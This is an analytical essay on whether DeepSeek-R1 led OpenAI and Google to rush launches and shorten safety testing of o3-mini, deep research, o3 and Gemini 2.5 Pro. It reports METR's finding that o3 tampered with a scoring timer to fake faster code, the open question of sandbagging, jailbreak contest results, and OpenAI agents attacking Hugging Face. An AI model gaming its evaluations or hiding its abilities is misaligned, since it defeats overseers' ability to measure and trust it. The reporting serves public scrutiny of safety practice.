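OpenAI launched o3-mini eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, but it had done most of the work before R1 came out. In December, a month before R1's release, o3-mini at its highest setting had a rating of 2073 on Codeforces, a site for programming contests. That is close to the 2130 that Mowshowitz gives for the launch. OpenAI had also chosen a checkpoint for the public jailbreak contest by 4 January.

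R1 could still have affected the final round of tests. OpenAI wrote that it ran evaluations throughout development and made "a final sweep before model launch". If it released the version that Altman called final on 17 January, it had at most two weeks for that sweep. A company in a hurry could have skipped some tests or spent less time drawing out the model's abilities. The system card has no obvious gaps, though. It covers all four of the risk areas OpenAI tracked at the time and includes slow work with people that would be likely to be dropped in a rush, such as the week-long biology study and 123 conversations between nuclear experts and the research version. But OpenAI didn't date these studies, and it may have finished them before R1 came out.

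OpenAI could also still have made small changes to the model in those eleven days. It described the tested version as the final checkpoint "as of Jan 31" and warned that the model's performance in use might vary. Any changes were probably minor, because OpenAI had already finalised a version.

At this point, OpenAI's commercial decisions were the easiest to change. Without any new training, it could quickly adjust who got the model, how many messages they could send and how much of the model's reasoning they could see. Customers comparing ChatGPT with DeepSeek could see these changes.

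### Deep research and its late system card

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February, two days after o3-mini. This ChatGPT feature searches the web in many steps and writes a report on what it finds. At first only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, the most expensive individual plan, could use it. It ran on an early version of the full o3, a stronger model than o3-mini that OpenAI had not yet released separately.

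OpenAI published a system card for o3-mini at launch, but did not do so for deep research. In early February Mowshowitz wrote that he saw no sign that OpenAI had tested deep research as its Preparedness Framework called for. He argued that o3-mini's test results were not a substitute, because a system that can search the web and work through long tasks may be more dangerous than a model that only answers questions.

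OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) on 25 February, when it extended deep research beyond Pro, 23 days after the Pro launch. The card states that OpenAI carried out safety testing, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews before that launch. If this is accurate, Mowshowitz was right that the public had no evidence of the tests but wrong to suspect that OpenAI hadn't run them.

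Deep research needed its own tests because it was better than o3-mini at hacking. OpenAI gave both systems more than 100 hacking challenges, in which the model has to find a secret string hidden in a vulnerable computer system. Without web access, deep research solved 55% of the college-level challenges and 47% of the professional ones, while o3-mini solved 21% of each. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated Medium for cybersecurity.

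The biology results were more worrying. Based on several tests, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. A model that reached that point would be rated High, and the company's rules did not allow it to deploy a model still rated High after safeguards were applied. OpenAI rated deep research Medium. Pro subscribers were therefore using a system that OpenAI considered close to its limit for release, and for three weeks nobody outside the company could read that assessment.

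OpenAI also didn't say which test results it already had on 2 February. It wrote that it "took the time" before the wider release to do more human probing and automated testing for select risks, so at least some testing came after the first customers had access.

Checking the results of the hacking tests, for example, may have taken extra time. When deep research could search the web, it solved 70% of the professional challenges, but it sometimes found published solutions. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and removed those in which it had. This lowered the single-attempt success rate on professional challenges with web access from 29.6% to 17.7%, and the advantage of web access disappeared. OpenAI could have rated the model before doing this analysis, since even the inflated scores were below its threshold for High, but publishing those scores uncorrected would have been misleading.

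Releasing deep research to Pro subscribers first kept the number of users down while OpenAI did this work. In its assessment of persuasion, the company argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, expensive to run and available only in limited amounts. That argument weakens as OpenAI raises the limits, whereas the results of the hacking and biology tests don't depend on how many people have access.

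There is no good evidence that R1 delayed deep research's system card. OpenAI had already been slow to publish GPT-4o's system card in 2024. R1 might have led OpenAI to launch deep research before the card was ready, but only if it brought the launch forward at all.

### The releases Altman might have meant

Altman's post of about 28 January is the strongest evidence that R1 changed OpenAI's launch dates. In it, the head of the company responded to a specific open-weight competitor and said that releases would come sooner. But he didn't say which ones, and he had reason to reassure customers and investors that OpenAI would respond. Whether he kept the promise has to be judged from the releases that followed.

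OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, in line with a schedule from December, so the launch was probably not a response to DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI also updated GPT-4o on 29 January, with more recent knowledge and better maths and image understanding. This update was modest and had no announced date, and OpenAI regularly made similar ones.

Deep research is a more likely example of a release that OpenAI moved forward. It came out five days after the promise, and OpenAI had not announced a date for it, so the company could have changed the date without outsiders noticing. OpenAI also launched it before the system card was ready, which would make sense if the company was in a hurry. But OpenAI could not have built and tested the product in five days, so at most R1 led it to launch an almost finished product a few weeks early. Google already had a similar feature, also called Deep Research, and OpenAI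 had reason to compete with it regardless of what DeepSeek did.

The full o3 came later than Altman had indicated in December, when he said it would follow shortly after o3-mini. Around the time of the o3-mini launch, OpenAI staff told users on Reddit to expect o3 in "more than a few weeks, less than a few months". Mowshowitz took this to mean about a month, and he thought R1 made an early launch more likely. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, two and a half months after o3-mini. OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* states that this was the first launch under the second version of the Preparedness Framework. R1 did not make o3 arrive ahead of the December plan, but a late launch can still follow hurried testing if a company spends the extra time on training or other products.

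None of these releases came out before a date that OpenAI had announced. Altman may have moved internal dates, most likely for deep research. His statement shows that R1 made him want to release products faster, but it doesn't show that OpenAI did so.

### Free access and visible reasoning

R1 more clearly affected what OpenAI offered its users. When o3-mini launched, people without a subscription could use a reasoning model in ChatGPT for the first time. OpenAI also tripled the daily limit for Plus and Team subscribers, from 50 messages with o1-mini to 150 with o3-mini.

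On 23 January, three days after R1 came out, Altman announced free access to o3-mini without naming a competitor. OpenAI could have been planning this anyway. It had given free users GPT-4o mini on the day that model launched in July 2024, and o3-mini was also a small model that cost less to run than its larger relatives. But OpenAI had kept o1-mini, another small model, for paying customers, and it changed its approach just as DeepSeek was offering a comparable reasoning model for free. R1 probably contributed to the decision, or at least to the timing of the announcement.

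If DeepSeek did influence the launch of o3-mini, its free chatbot may have mattered more than the published weights. People who use a chatbot don't download the model, so a free closed chatbot of the same quality would have put similar pressure on ChatGPT. Open weights matter more to businesses that buy tokens or run their own servers, and OpenAI advertised o3-mini to them as its most cost-efficient reasoning model.

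Free access let many more people use o3-mini, which contestants in the Gray Swan contest had successfully attacked about twice as often as o1. Mowshowitz wrote that a model with the same abilities as o1 is less safe if it is faster and cheaper, because people can do more with it. He wasn't very worried about o3-mini, since o1 and its more powerful version were already available to subscribers. In the system card, OpenAI listed live monitoring and targeted investigations among its safeguards.

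R1's clearest effect on an OpenAI product was on how much of the model's reasoning users could see. DeepSeek let users read R1's reasoning as it worked, while OpenAI had shown much less of o1's. In the Reddit session where Altman said OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" over open source, the company also promised to show "a much more helpful and detailed" version of the reasoning soon. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI credited R1 with changing its mind, and o3-mini already showed far more than o1 had. OpenAI never credited R1 in this way for the launch date of o3-mini or for free access.

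OpenAI still had a reason to withhold some of the reasoning, because competitors can train their own models on a model's written reasoning, a technique known as distillation. BGR reported that OpenAI had recently said DeepSeek might have used ChatGPT in this way without permission. In deep research, a separate copy of o3-mini summarised the reasoning for users, and OpenAI ran its standard safety tests on that copy as well.

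## OpenAI's o3 and the reported cut in safety-testing time

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI launched o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. The newspaper's eight sources included OpenAI staff and people at outside groups that test the company's models. DeepSeek had released R1 less than three months earlier, and some later accounts presented the cut as a response to that release.

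### What the insiders said

The story contrasted o3 with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, GPT-4 went through six months of testing, while o3's testers had only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week. The insiders also said that OpenAI's tests had become less thorough and were getting fewer resources. One current tester called the pace "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious.

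OpenAI also gave testers checkpoints of the model and then continued to develop it, which a former technical employee called bad practice.

The insiders also thought that OpenAI did too little fine-tuning to find out how people might misuse its models. To test how much an attacker could improve a model's abilities in biology, for example, testers can train it further on specialised material and repeat the biology tests. This is slow because it requires a custom dataset, computing power and outside experts. OpenAI had promised such tests, but according to the story it had run them only on older, less capable models. The Decoder notes that in o3-mini's safety report OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o on one biological task and none for its newer models.

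Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI said automated tests had made the work more efficient and the checkpoints were almost identical to the released models. It also pointed out that no agreed standard requires fine-tuning, and said it followed best practice and documented what it did. A spokesperson later told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that OpenAI's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and that descriptions of reduced testing weren't "very fair". None of these replies specified how long testers had.

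The story is good evidence that at least some testers had much less time than before. It relies on eight people, which is a lot for a report of this kind, and they worked both inside and outside the company. But an outside tester may not know what OpenAI's staff had been doing in the two months before that tester got access.

### The rivals in the story

The insiders said OpenAI wanted to release models faster to keep up with competitors. The Decoder and City AM both name these competitors as Meta, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Of the three, only Meta's main models were open-weight. Google and xAI had published the weights of some models but kept their best ones closed.

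Other outlets seem to have added DeepSeek when they retold the story. Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), describes what the sources said, then mentions DeepSeek in a paragraph about OpenAI's competitive position. Five days later, TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) linked the shorter tests particularly to open-weight models from companies like DeepSeek, without attributing the link to anyone. A brief summary by Chivers (2025), *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, names no competitor.

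The insiders' account supports the claim that competition shortened testing, but they didn't single out open models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was similarly general, saying of the AI companies, "they're all in a rush."

### METR's evaluation of o3

METR tested o3 and o4-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI launched on the same day. In the o3 system card, OpenAI wrote that METR's work had "spanned 15 days". The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI model to date* describes a three-week evaluation before release. Both could be right if METR got access three weeks before the launch and spent 15 days on the tests. To finish 15 days of work before the launch, METR must have started by 1 April, so it was already testing the models when the Financial Times story appeared.

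METR tested earlier checkpoints of both models. OpenAI wrote that outside assessors as a group had received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, but it mentioned only the earlier versions when describing METR's work. OpenAI also gave METR some, but not all, of its internal test results.

METR estimates the longest task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete on its own half the time. Its estimates were about an hour and a half for o3 and an hour and a quarter for o4-mini. These were the highest estimates for any public models and exceeded what METR had projected from earlier progress.

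METR was dissatisfied with how little time it had to test o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying it ran the evaluation "in a relatively short time" and tried only simple agent scaffolds, which are software that lets a model run commands, read the results and try again. METR expected o3 to score higher if testers put more effort into drawing out its abilities.

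METR's earlier work on o1 shows how much that effort can matter. METR estimated that about 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious, for example because the model had misused its tools. If a model failed 60 of 100 tasks and 70% of those failures were spurious, better scaffolding could raise its score from 40 to as high as 82. Finding and fixing such faults takes repeated attempts, so a tester who runs out of time will probably underestimate the model.

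METR did find a serious problem in its 15 days with o3. The model tried to cheat in about 1% of all attempts. In one task, o3 was supposed to make a piece of code run faster, but in 5 of 24 experiments it succeeded in tampering with the scoring instead, for instance by changing the timer so that it recorded an implausibly short time. METR counted these attempts as failures.

METR couldn't rule out that o3 had hidden some of its abilities during the tests, a behaviour called sandbagging. It saw no sign of this in the model's answers, but thought reliable detection would probably require studying the model's internal reasoning. More weeks with the same access would not have solved this. METR did not conclude that o3 posed a significant catastrophic risk, but it warned that testing a model's capabilities shortly before release isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself.

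METR's experience therefore supports the insiders' claim that outside testers had days or weeks instead of months, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI's own staff were equally short of time.

### What OpenAI tested in o3

OpenAI had been running some version of o3 for months. It publicly showed the model's test results on 20 December 2024 (as Willison recorded at the time), 117 days before the launch. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it ran automated tests throughout training and again on the versions it was considering for release. The final model therefore did go through safety tests, but the last round was automated.

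OpenAI asked human red teamers to look for weaknesses in how o3 handled images, and gave them several near-final checkpoints over the course of the exercise. It combined the results, so readers can't tell whether the last checkpoint was safer than the first. The American and British AI safety institutes also had early access. OpenAI listed the areas they tested, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, but didn't say how long they had.

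The biology tests in the o3 system card look less extensive than those for o3-mini three months earlier. OpenAI's overview lists four tests for o3, all made up of questions about laboratory work or biological threats. The o3-mini card had also included a week-long study with seven biology experts. OpenAI may have seen little point in repeating it, because all seven had already found o3-mini, the weaker model, significantly useful. But a shortage of time would also have been a reason to drop a study that slow.

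Some other tests disappeared because OpenAI had changed its rules. It published the second version of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April, the day before o3's launch, and this version no longer tracked persuasion or nuclear weapons. The o3 card could therefore be shorter than the o3-mini card even if nobody had rushed the testing. But OpenAI wrote the new rules itself, under the same competitive pressure.

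Testing of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks became more demanding. OpenAI built two simulated computer networks and asked o3 to break in and reach a goal, with 30 attempts in each set-up for one network and 16 for the other. o3 succeeded on neither network unless testers gave it part of the solution. Pattern Labs, an outside company, tested the model on 36 more challenges. It solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. This work suggests that OpenAI was not cutting every kind of test.

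The insiders' complaint about fine-tuning seems justified. For several tests, OpenAI trained a version of o3 to answer dangerous questions instead of refusing them. Testing that version shows what o3 can already do without its refusals, but the training doesn't teach it anything new about biology. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the new framework overall but criticised the company for "quietly reducing its safety commitments", according to Obsolete. He was referring to OpenAI's earlier promise to test models fine-tuned to perform better in risky areas.

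OpenAI had a reasonable argument for doing less of this testing with a closed model, because attackers couldn't download o3 and train it themselves. But someone could steal the weights, and the developer itself may build specialised versions. *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* argues that companies sometimes have such versions internally and don't appear to test them, although those versions may well outperform the general model in their field.

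### GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1

The six months for GPT-4 were the time between OpenAI having the model and releasing it, not six months of continuous testing. OpenAI wrote that it had "waited over 6 months to deploy" GPT-4 because it wanted to understand the model better. An individual tester might have used very little of that time. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023), one outside security expert said that she had spent about 10 hours testing GPT-4 directly, mostly with a version that lacked the safety training.

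OpenAI gave GPT-4 much more testing time than o3, but the record doesn't show that it ran the fine-tuning tests that critics said were missing in 2025. The *GPT-4 System Card* explicitly leaves custom fine-tuning out of its scope, along with the model's ability to read images.

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, before Llama 3.1 and eight months before R1. That July, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had compressed the model's safety tests into about a week. This report also relied on insiders, and OpenAI has not published a testing schedule that would confirm or refute it. If it is right, most of the fall in testing time from six months to a few days happened before any open-weight model came close to OpenAI's best. Competition from Google, another closed developer, is a more obvious reason for haste because OpenAI launched GPT-4o one day before Google's annual developer conference,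 though that timing could also be a coincidence.

Complaints about OpenAI's priorities also predated R1. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future, more powerful AI, left the company in May 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Obsolete.

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was publishing safety results from versions of a model other than the one it released. In December, Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that o1 seemed to do worse than the older o1-preview on several of OpenAI's own tests. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run its dangerous-capability tests on an earlier checkpoint, which was worse at following instructions. Roon said that OpenAI had to write more system cards because progress was so rapid, and that the tests were meant to show that a model wasn't dangerous, not to measure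 its full ability.

Mowshowitz objected that this defeated the purpose of the tests, because a low score on a dangerous task is no longer reassuring if the released model is better than the one tested. He wouldn't have been surprised if o1 deserved a Medium rating in more areas than OpenAI had given it, though he doubted that it would reach High. He thought the same mistakes could lead a company to underrate a later, more dangerous model. This was a month before R1 was released, so R1 can't have started the checkpoint problem in the Financial Times story.

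### Documented testing windows

METR, an outside tester, apparently had about ten days with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, and it reported afterwards that it could not confidently put an upper limit on their capabilities. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, METR received an earlier checkpoint one week before the launch.

The table puts these figures next to the others. An empty cell means that there is no confirmed information.

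| Model | Launch | Who had access | Version | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | OpenAI | | more than 6 months |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | OpenAI's own testers | | about a week, according to insiders |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | | about 10 days |
| o1 | December 2024 | METR | earlier checkpoint | |
| o3-mini | January 2025 | contestants at Gray Swan | near-final checkpoint | 27 days |
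| o3-mini | January 2025 | two Spanish universities | beta version | at least 10 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | earlier checkpoint | 1 week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | earlier checkpoints | 15 days of work |
| o3 | April 2025 | some other testers | | less than a week, according to insiders |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | | | |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | | | |
| GPT-5.6 | June 2026 | US government | | |
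| Claude models (Anthropic) | 2026 | | | |
| Gemini models (Google) | 2026 | | | |

The table doesn't clearly show testing windows getting shorter after R1, as we would expect if open rivals had caused the cuts. The largest drop came between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, when the best open models were still well behind. After R1, METR had one week with GPT-4.5 and then at least twice as long with o3. The week for GPT-4.5 may mean OpenAI was hurrying in the first weeks after R1, but it is a single case, and METR had only about ten days with o1-preview, before R1.

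This assessment could change if we knew how long METR had to test o1. TechCrunch reported that METR had less time with o3 than with earlier models. If METR had five weeks with o1 in late 2024, for example, its testing time would have fallen sharply between o1 and o3, with R1 released in between. That would fit the claim about open rivals better, but Google's progress would explain the cut equally well.

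The table is also a poor basis for the popular comparison of six months with a few days. Six months is how long OpenAI held back the finished GPT-4, while a few days is how long certain people could use a version of o3. OpenAI released o3 almost four months after first demonstrating it publicly, and one expert's hands-on testing of GPT-4 took 10 hours. The insiders knew what they were comparing and still thought that testing had become much shorter, which is a reason to believe them about the direction of the change, though its size is less certain.

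The table can't show whether closed developers in general shortened their tests, because the cells for Anthropic and Google are empty. The US government had access to GPT-5.6 before the launch, but it is unknown for how long. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump had signed an order that month under which developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it. That is only a maximum, so it can't fill the gap in the table. At the government's request, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners.

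By late 2026 OpenAI was also moving towards earlier outside testing. On 16 November it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups to examine its models during training and internal use. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo would have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz welcomed this but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September. Earlier access could answer METR's objection that tests on a fully trained model allow only limited assurances. It also makes the length of the testing window a less useful measure, because testers may have seen a model long before OpenAI chose it for release.

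### Other reasons for shorter tests

Competition from closed developers explains the reported cut at least as well as R1 does. Two of the three rivals in the story kept their main models closed. According to Obsolete, many people considered Google's newly released Gemini 2.5 Pro the most capable model on the market. A company that wants the best model has to respond to whoever is ahead, whether or not that competitor publishes its weights.

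R1 could still have added to the pressure. Altman had promised in late January to bring some releases forward because of R1, and o3 was the strongest model OpenAI had in preparation. But o3 came out later than OpenAI had indicated in December. For R1 to have shortened o3's tests, OpenAI would have had to delay the model for other reasons and then save time at the end. That is possible, since the extra time from a delay may not be used for testing, but no insider is known to have described this happening.

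OpenAI attributed the shorter testing time to automation, which can save time without making a test worse. To measure o3's hacking skills, OpenAI gave it more than 100 challenges and ran each one 16 times. With enough computers, these 1,600-plus attempts can run at the same time, while repeating them by hand would take people months. A company can also reuse earlier results. For example, OpenAI had 19 scientists answer a set of biology questions and can compare later models with their scores.

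Automation doesn't help much with work that people have to design for each model. Somebody has to notice that o3 changed the timer, recognise this as cheating and check how often it happened elsewhere. Fine-tuning a model to test its potential for misuse also requires new data and expert judgement. Automation may therefore explain why routine testing took days, but not why OpenAI left out the slower work.

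Another possible reason is that each new model differed less from the last one, so earlier results remained useful. This argument is fair for a small update but weak for o3, which took about ten times as much computing power to train as o1, as Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune. Given 12 attempts at each task, o3 also solved 59% of the professional hacking challenges, up from 21% for o3-mini, and METR's projections from earlier models were too low.

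The number of launches probably mattered more. OpenAI had six in the eleven weeks between 31 January and 16 April 2025: o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. A safety team of the same size would have had less time for each even if nobody had told it to hurry, and Roon had already given the growing number of system cards as a reason for the problems with o1. Competition may be one reason OpenAI released so often, but if so, it affected the whole schedule, which makes it hard to identify a single rival's release as the cause.

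OpenAI was willing to slow down again in 2026. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now required a safety review before a model could move from training to internal use and from there to customers, and that this slowed its releases. It introduced these reviews after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Open competitors still existed then, so their presence alone doesn't force a developer to keep its tests short.

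### Models without a system card of their own

Failing to publish a system card is a separate problem from testing a model only briefly, since a company can test for months and publish nothing, or publish a long report on a few days' work. Several OpenAI releases had no system card of their own, and critics have sometimes treated this as proof that the company skipped the tests.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report on 14 April 2025, three days after the Financial Times story. The company told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so would not get a separate system card. OpenAI had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish safety results for its frontier models, so the promise applied only if GPT-4.1 counted as one. The launch announcement called GPT-4.1 a major improvement on GPT-4o in coding and in following instructions. But OpenAI already sold more capable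 reasoning models, and a new model that is weaker than an existing one adds less risk.

Obsolete pointed out that OpenAI had not always published safety reports at launch, even for systems it called frontier models. Its report on deep research, which used that label, came weeks after the launch. Google was also late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These cases show that publication had become less dependable in early 2025. They don't show how long anyone tested GPT-4.1, and no evidence connects that model's missing system card to an open-weight rival.

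OpenAI launched two Pro versions of its reasoning models, GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, without a system card for either. The card for GPT-5.4 covered only the ordinary version, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both Pro models were among the strongest systems available, and GPT-5.4 Pro was possibly the best in the world at some expert-level questions.

OpenAI would probably say that it had already tested the weights. It said that an earlier model, o3-pro, used the same underlying model as o3 and that the o3 system card contained the safety details. A Pro version seems to attempt a problem several times in parallel and then choose or combine the best results. If the underlying model is safe whatever software people build around it, a Pro version should be safe too. OpenAI has not explicitly repeated this explanation for GPT-5.2 Pro or GPT-5.4 Pro.

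The argument works better for some risks than for others. A model that refuses to help with a weapon will probably refuse in most of its parallel attempts. Its skill at a task, however, can rise considerably. Suppose it solves a certain problem in 30% of attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94

The real gain is smaller, because attempts by the same model tend to fail in the same way and the system may choose a wrong answer. But a test result of 30% would still understate what a Pro customer could get.

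OpenAI's hacking tests partly account for what a Pro version could do. OpenAI counted a challenge as solved by o3 if any of 12 attempts succeeded, which resembles what a Pro version does when it can recognise a correct solution. A multiple-choice biology test with one answer per question doesn't account for this.

In GPT-5's system card, OpenAI wrote that most safety results for the ordinary version were strong proxies for the Pro version, so it had not repeated those tests. But it tested the Pro version separately on biology, where the model was close to the threshold for High risk. By the same reasoning, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro would need at least their own biology tests. OpenAI may have run them without publishing the results.

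Some evidence suggests that the difference is large enough to matter. When outside researchers tested GPT-5.2 Pro on reading figures from biology papers, it did about as well without tools as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a later model, did with them. The test covers ordinary scientific work, not weapons knowledge, but someone estimating the risk from GPT-5.2 Pro could not have found this result in any OpenAI safety report.

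When o3-pro came out, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, argued that companies publish "system" cards because the model isn't the only thing that matters. He said that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment wasn't a good use of time, it should have said so.

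## Google and Anthropic after DeepSeek-R1

In the two months after R1's release, Google launched a series of Gemini models. It published the model card for the strongest one 22 days after that model's launch. Anthropic kept its prices unchanged, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay in favour of restricting chip exports to China.

### The Google memo and Gemma

Google's staff were arguing about open models long before R1. In early April 2023, a senior engineer circulated a memo claiming that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over open models. Fortune (2023) later named Luke Sernau as the author. Someone leaked the memo, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text on 4 May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*.

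Sernau was struck by how fast outsiders had improved Meta's first Llama model in the month since its weights leaked. With a technique called LoRA, developers train a much smaller set of numbers that adjusts a model's weights instead of retraining all of them, so one person could adapt a model in an evening for about $100. Sernau doubted that customers would pay for a restricted Google product if a free one of similar quality existed. He wanted Google to put more work into small models and publish the weights of some of them. He also made an early form of the marginal-risk argument, that keeping models closed did little to prevent misuse because anyone with bad intentions could use a freely available model instead.

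Sernau's evidence that open models were nearly as good was thin. The open model Vicuna had roughly matched Google's chatbot Bard in a comparison judged by GPT-4, a method Sernau called suspect. In another comparison, users preferred the open model Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time, a figure that counts every tie in Koala's favour. Patel and Ahmad disagreed with the memo and stressed that it was one employee's opinion. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, later told The Verge that he believed the memo was real but disagreed with its conclusions.

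Google nevertheless did part of what Sernau had recommended. In February 2024 it released the first models in Gemma, an open-weight series developed alongside the closed Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* describes the Gemma models as "lightweight" and lists four main generations, the latest from April 2026. Google has also released versions for narrower jobs, such as writing code. DiffusionGemma, an experimental model from June 2026, has 26 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. According to Android Authority's *DiffusionGemma is Google's fastest AI yet* (2026), it can run on a high-end consumer graphics card and is up to four times faster than ordinary models, but it writes less well than Gemma 4.

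Google gives up little revenue by publishing small open models like Gemma, because they can't replace its strongest Gemini model. Sernau's memo may have encouraged Google to publish them, though they were also an obvious response to Llama. R1 can't have been the reason, since Gemma was almost a year old when DeepSeek released R1.

### Gemini in February and March 2025

On 5 February 2025, 16 days after R1 came out, Google (2025) announced several launches at once:

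- Gemini 2.0 Flash became generally available, so developers could build finished products with it.
- Gemini 2.0 Pro, Google's best model for coding, came out as an "experimental" version for developers and paying subscribers.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, entered public preview.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an experimental reasoning model, became available to users of the Gemini app.

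LatestLY's *Gemini 2.0 Now Available to Everyone* presented the launch as an attempt to compete with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but gave no evidence of Google's motives. Google had done much of the work before R1 came out. It had released an experimental 2.0 Flash in December, and developers had already commented on early versions of Gemini 2.0.

Google's release of Flash Thinking to app users is the move most likely to have been a response to R1, because it gave them a reasoning model when DeepSeek was offering one for free. But OpenAI had added o3-mini to the free version of ChatGPT five days earlier, which gave Google an equally good reason to release the model.

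R1 put little pressure on Google's prices. Flash-Lite cost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose price Google had cut in August 2024. Willison gives its input price as 7.5 cents per million tokens. On the 80/20 mix, Flash-Lite cost 12 cents per million tokens, about a seventh of DeepSeek's price for R1. R1 was a stronger model, but customers who mainly wanted cheap tokens already had a much cheaper closed model.

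Google launched its next flagship, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 25 March, nine weeks after R1 and, according to VentureBeat, three months after the Gemini 2.0 family. In *Gemini 2.5*, Kavukcuoglu (2025) announced an "experimental" version that developers and Gemini Advanced subscribers could use that day. Google had not yet set a price for large-scale use. It had also offered 2.0 Pro as a free preview, so the lack of a price may not mean that the launch was hurried.

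Google hadn't announced a launch date for Gemini 2.5 Pro in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether it brought the launch forward. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, so a version with that knowledge can't have been tested for more than twelve weeks before the launch. The testing window was probably much shorter, because Google also had to finish training the model in those weeks.

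### The late model card

Kavukcuoglu's announcement didn't mention safety, and Google published no model card with it. On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that more documentation was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google published the card on 16 April, a delay almost as long as OpenAI's with deep research.

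According to the card, specialist teams did red teaming by hand and with automated tools, and evaluators from outside the development team checked the results independently. Google also ran tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for assessing dangerous capabilities. An internal council then decided on the release. A range of these evaluations took place before the launch, according to the card.

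Yet Google published figures only for automated tests of everyday behaviour. In one, the rate at which the model's text answers broke Google's content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The card contains no results on biological weapons or hacking, which Google left for a separate report. It names the exact model version used for the performance benchmarks, but not the one used for the safety tests.

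Google's staged releases help explain the delay. Gülen (2025), in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*, reports that Google published technical reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. According to Kahn and Nolan (2025), in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a spokesperson said a detailed safety report would appear "once per model family". A fuller document appeared on 28 April, according to TIME. Google's updated model card for the generally available version, *Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025), followed on 27 June.

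This policy has a serious weakness, because a model may never leave the experimental stage. Google DeepMind's list of model cards has none for Gemini 2.0 Pro, with a footnote saying it was only an experimental release, although subscribers and developers used it. The label shows customers how finished Google considers a product, but an experimental version can be misused as much as a final one.

Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, suggested two explanations for the missing results. Google might not have finished its safety tests, or it might have finished them and decided to wait for the full release before publishing. Google's statement of 2 April supports the second explanation, but the spokesperson mentioned only development tests and the independent internal checks. Google did not list its dangerous-capability tests until the card came out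 two weeks later, so some of that work may have been incomplete at launch, though there is no direct evidence of this.

### Google's promises

Critics argued that Google had broken commitments to governments. The newsletter Transformer called the launch of Gemini 2.5 Pro one of the most irresponsible in recent memory. It cited the White House commitments of July 2023, in which Google had promised to publish reports on major new models more powerful than the existing frontier, including the results of safety tests and tests for dangerous capabilities. The promise very likely applied to 2.5 Pro, because Google was advertising it as the leader on common benchmarks.

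Nolan and Kahn also cited a G7 code of conduct from October 2023 and the commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google promised there to explain how outsiders, including governments, were involved in assessing its models.

Google called the claim that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate". The passages its critics quoted from the White House commitments set no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still met them. But a report is most useful when people start using the model, and the first model card left out the dangerous-capability results.

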